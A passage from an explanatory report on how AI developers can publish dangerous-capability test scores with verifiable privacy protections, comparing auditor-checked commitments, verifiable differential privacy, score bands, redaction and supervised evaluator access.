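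If the auditor's result matches, the developer did not change the outcomes after seeing the noise or pick a favourable draw. The developer could still abandon an unlucky release and start again with a new commitment, so it should make only one commitment per report, on a date announced in advance. The calculation takes a fraction of a second; the main drawback is that someone trustworthy has to see the exact score, because opening the commitment to the public would let anyone remove the noise. The developer should keep the secret number until the auditor has finished and then delete it.

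### Verifiable differential privacy

Verifiable differential privacy lets the public check the noise without seeing the score. In Biswas and Cormode's method, the noise comes from counting heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

1. The developer commits to the test outcomes, chooses a secret 0 or 1 for each coin and commits to that too. It proves that each secret value is a 0 or a 1 without revealing which.
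2. The developer and the checker then toss a public coin for each secret value. Each of them commits to a random number before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.
3. If the public coin shows 1, the developer flips its secret value. The result is fair as long as either side behaved honestly, and only the developer knows it.
4. The developer adds the flipped and unflipped values to the number of solved tasks and publishes the total.

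Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values. The checker can therefore multiply the commitments to the outcomes and the coins and confirm that the product matches the published total.

In their experiment, Biswas and Cormode counted a million inputs and used 262,144 coins. On an eight-core Apple M1 processor, creating the proofs took 6.6 seconds, checking them took 6.7 seconds and tossing the public coins took 5.0 seconds. These times exclude sending data over a network.

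A capability score would need far fewer coins. The public's noise of 6 points, or 12 tasks, takes 576 coins, and at the same rate the proofs, checks and public coins would take about 0.04 seconds. The developer subtracts 288, the expected number of heads, so that the noise averages zero. The developer could also build the chain from these coins, using 16 for the regulator, adding 128 for customers and another 432 for the public. But 16 coins can never shift the count by more than 8 tasks, so the regulator could rule out some scores. Sixteen is also too few for Biswas and Cormode's privacy formula, which requires more than 30 coins.

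Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, developed a faster method for verifiable discrete Laplace noise (the two-sided geometric noise that also works in a chain). Its proofs took between one-fiftieth and one four-millionth as long to create as the coin method's. The largest gains came at very strong privacy levels, where the slowest coin-method times were estimated, not measured. The coin method is already fast at the example's noise levels, so the main benefit there would be the better-behaved noise. Discrete Gaussian noise remains difficult to verify because the usual way of generating it repeats a step an unpredictable number of times.

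Proofs can also guard against faulty privacy software. In 2026 Sun and He showed that someone could hide a backdoor in a differential privacy library that outsiders can't detect and that makes its outputs leak far more than the stated ε.

All these proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. Biswas and Cormode proved that no method can protect against both a developer and a checker with unlimited computing power. Their commitments depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. If someone found a fast solution, a developer could open its commitments to false values, although the hidden values would stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms affected by the weaknesses they announced in December, so a developer setting up such a system now should avoid relying on the discrete logarithm problem.

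None of these checks shows that the developer ran the test well. A developer could use poor prompts, allow the model too few attempts, test a weaker version, or record 124 solved tasks when the model had solved 136. The proof would then confirm that the published figure matched the false record. An outside evaluator could partly address this by marking the answers and making the commitments itself, but it would need enough access to judge how the developer had tested the model.

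### When each method is the better choice

For a single headline score, nested bands are usually better than noise. They are simple to explain, they never mislead when the developer is honest, and a dishonest developer can't blame a false score on noise. They work best when the developer reports only a few times a year and doesn't mind readers knowing which side of the threshold the model is on. They are a poor choice when one task's outcome is sensitive and an attacker may know most of the other outcomes.

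Nested noise is worth its extra complexity when the developer publishes many statistics from the same tasks or has to protect individual outcomes or trial participants. The developer then needs a running total of privacy loss, which bands can't provide. The developer should commit to the outcomes before drawing the noise and let an auditor check the result. Verifiable differential privacy is worth using if the public has to check the noise and no auditor has both the exact score and the public's trust.

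Redaction is the right choice when the danger lies in a method, a pathogen's name or a software flaw. The developer can remove that material and still publish an exact score, a score band or a noisy score.

Supervised access is necessary when a model's release depends on the result, because only someone who can examine the test can judge whether the score is meaningful. In the example, an outside evaluator would see the 124 solved tasks and how the developer had tested the model, while customers would receive a band of 60% to 70% and the public one of 60% to 80%. If the evaluator publicly confirmed that the score was below 65%, both bands would shrink to 60% to 65%.
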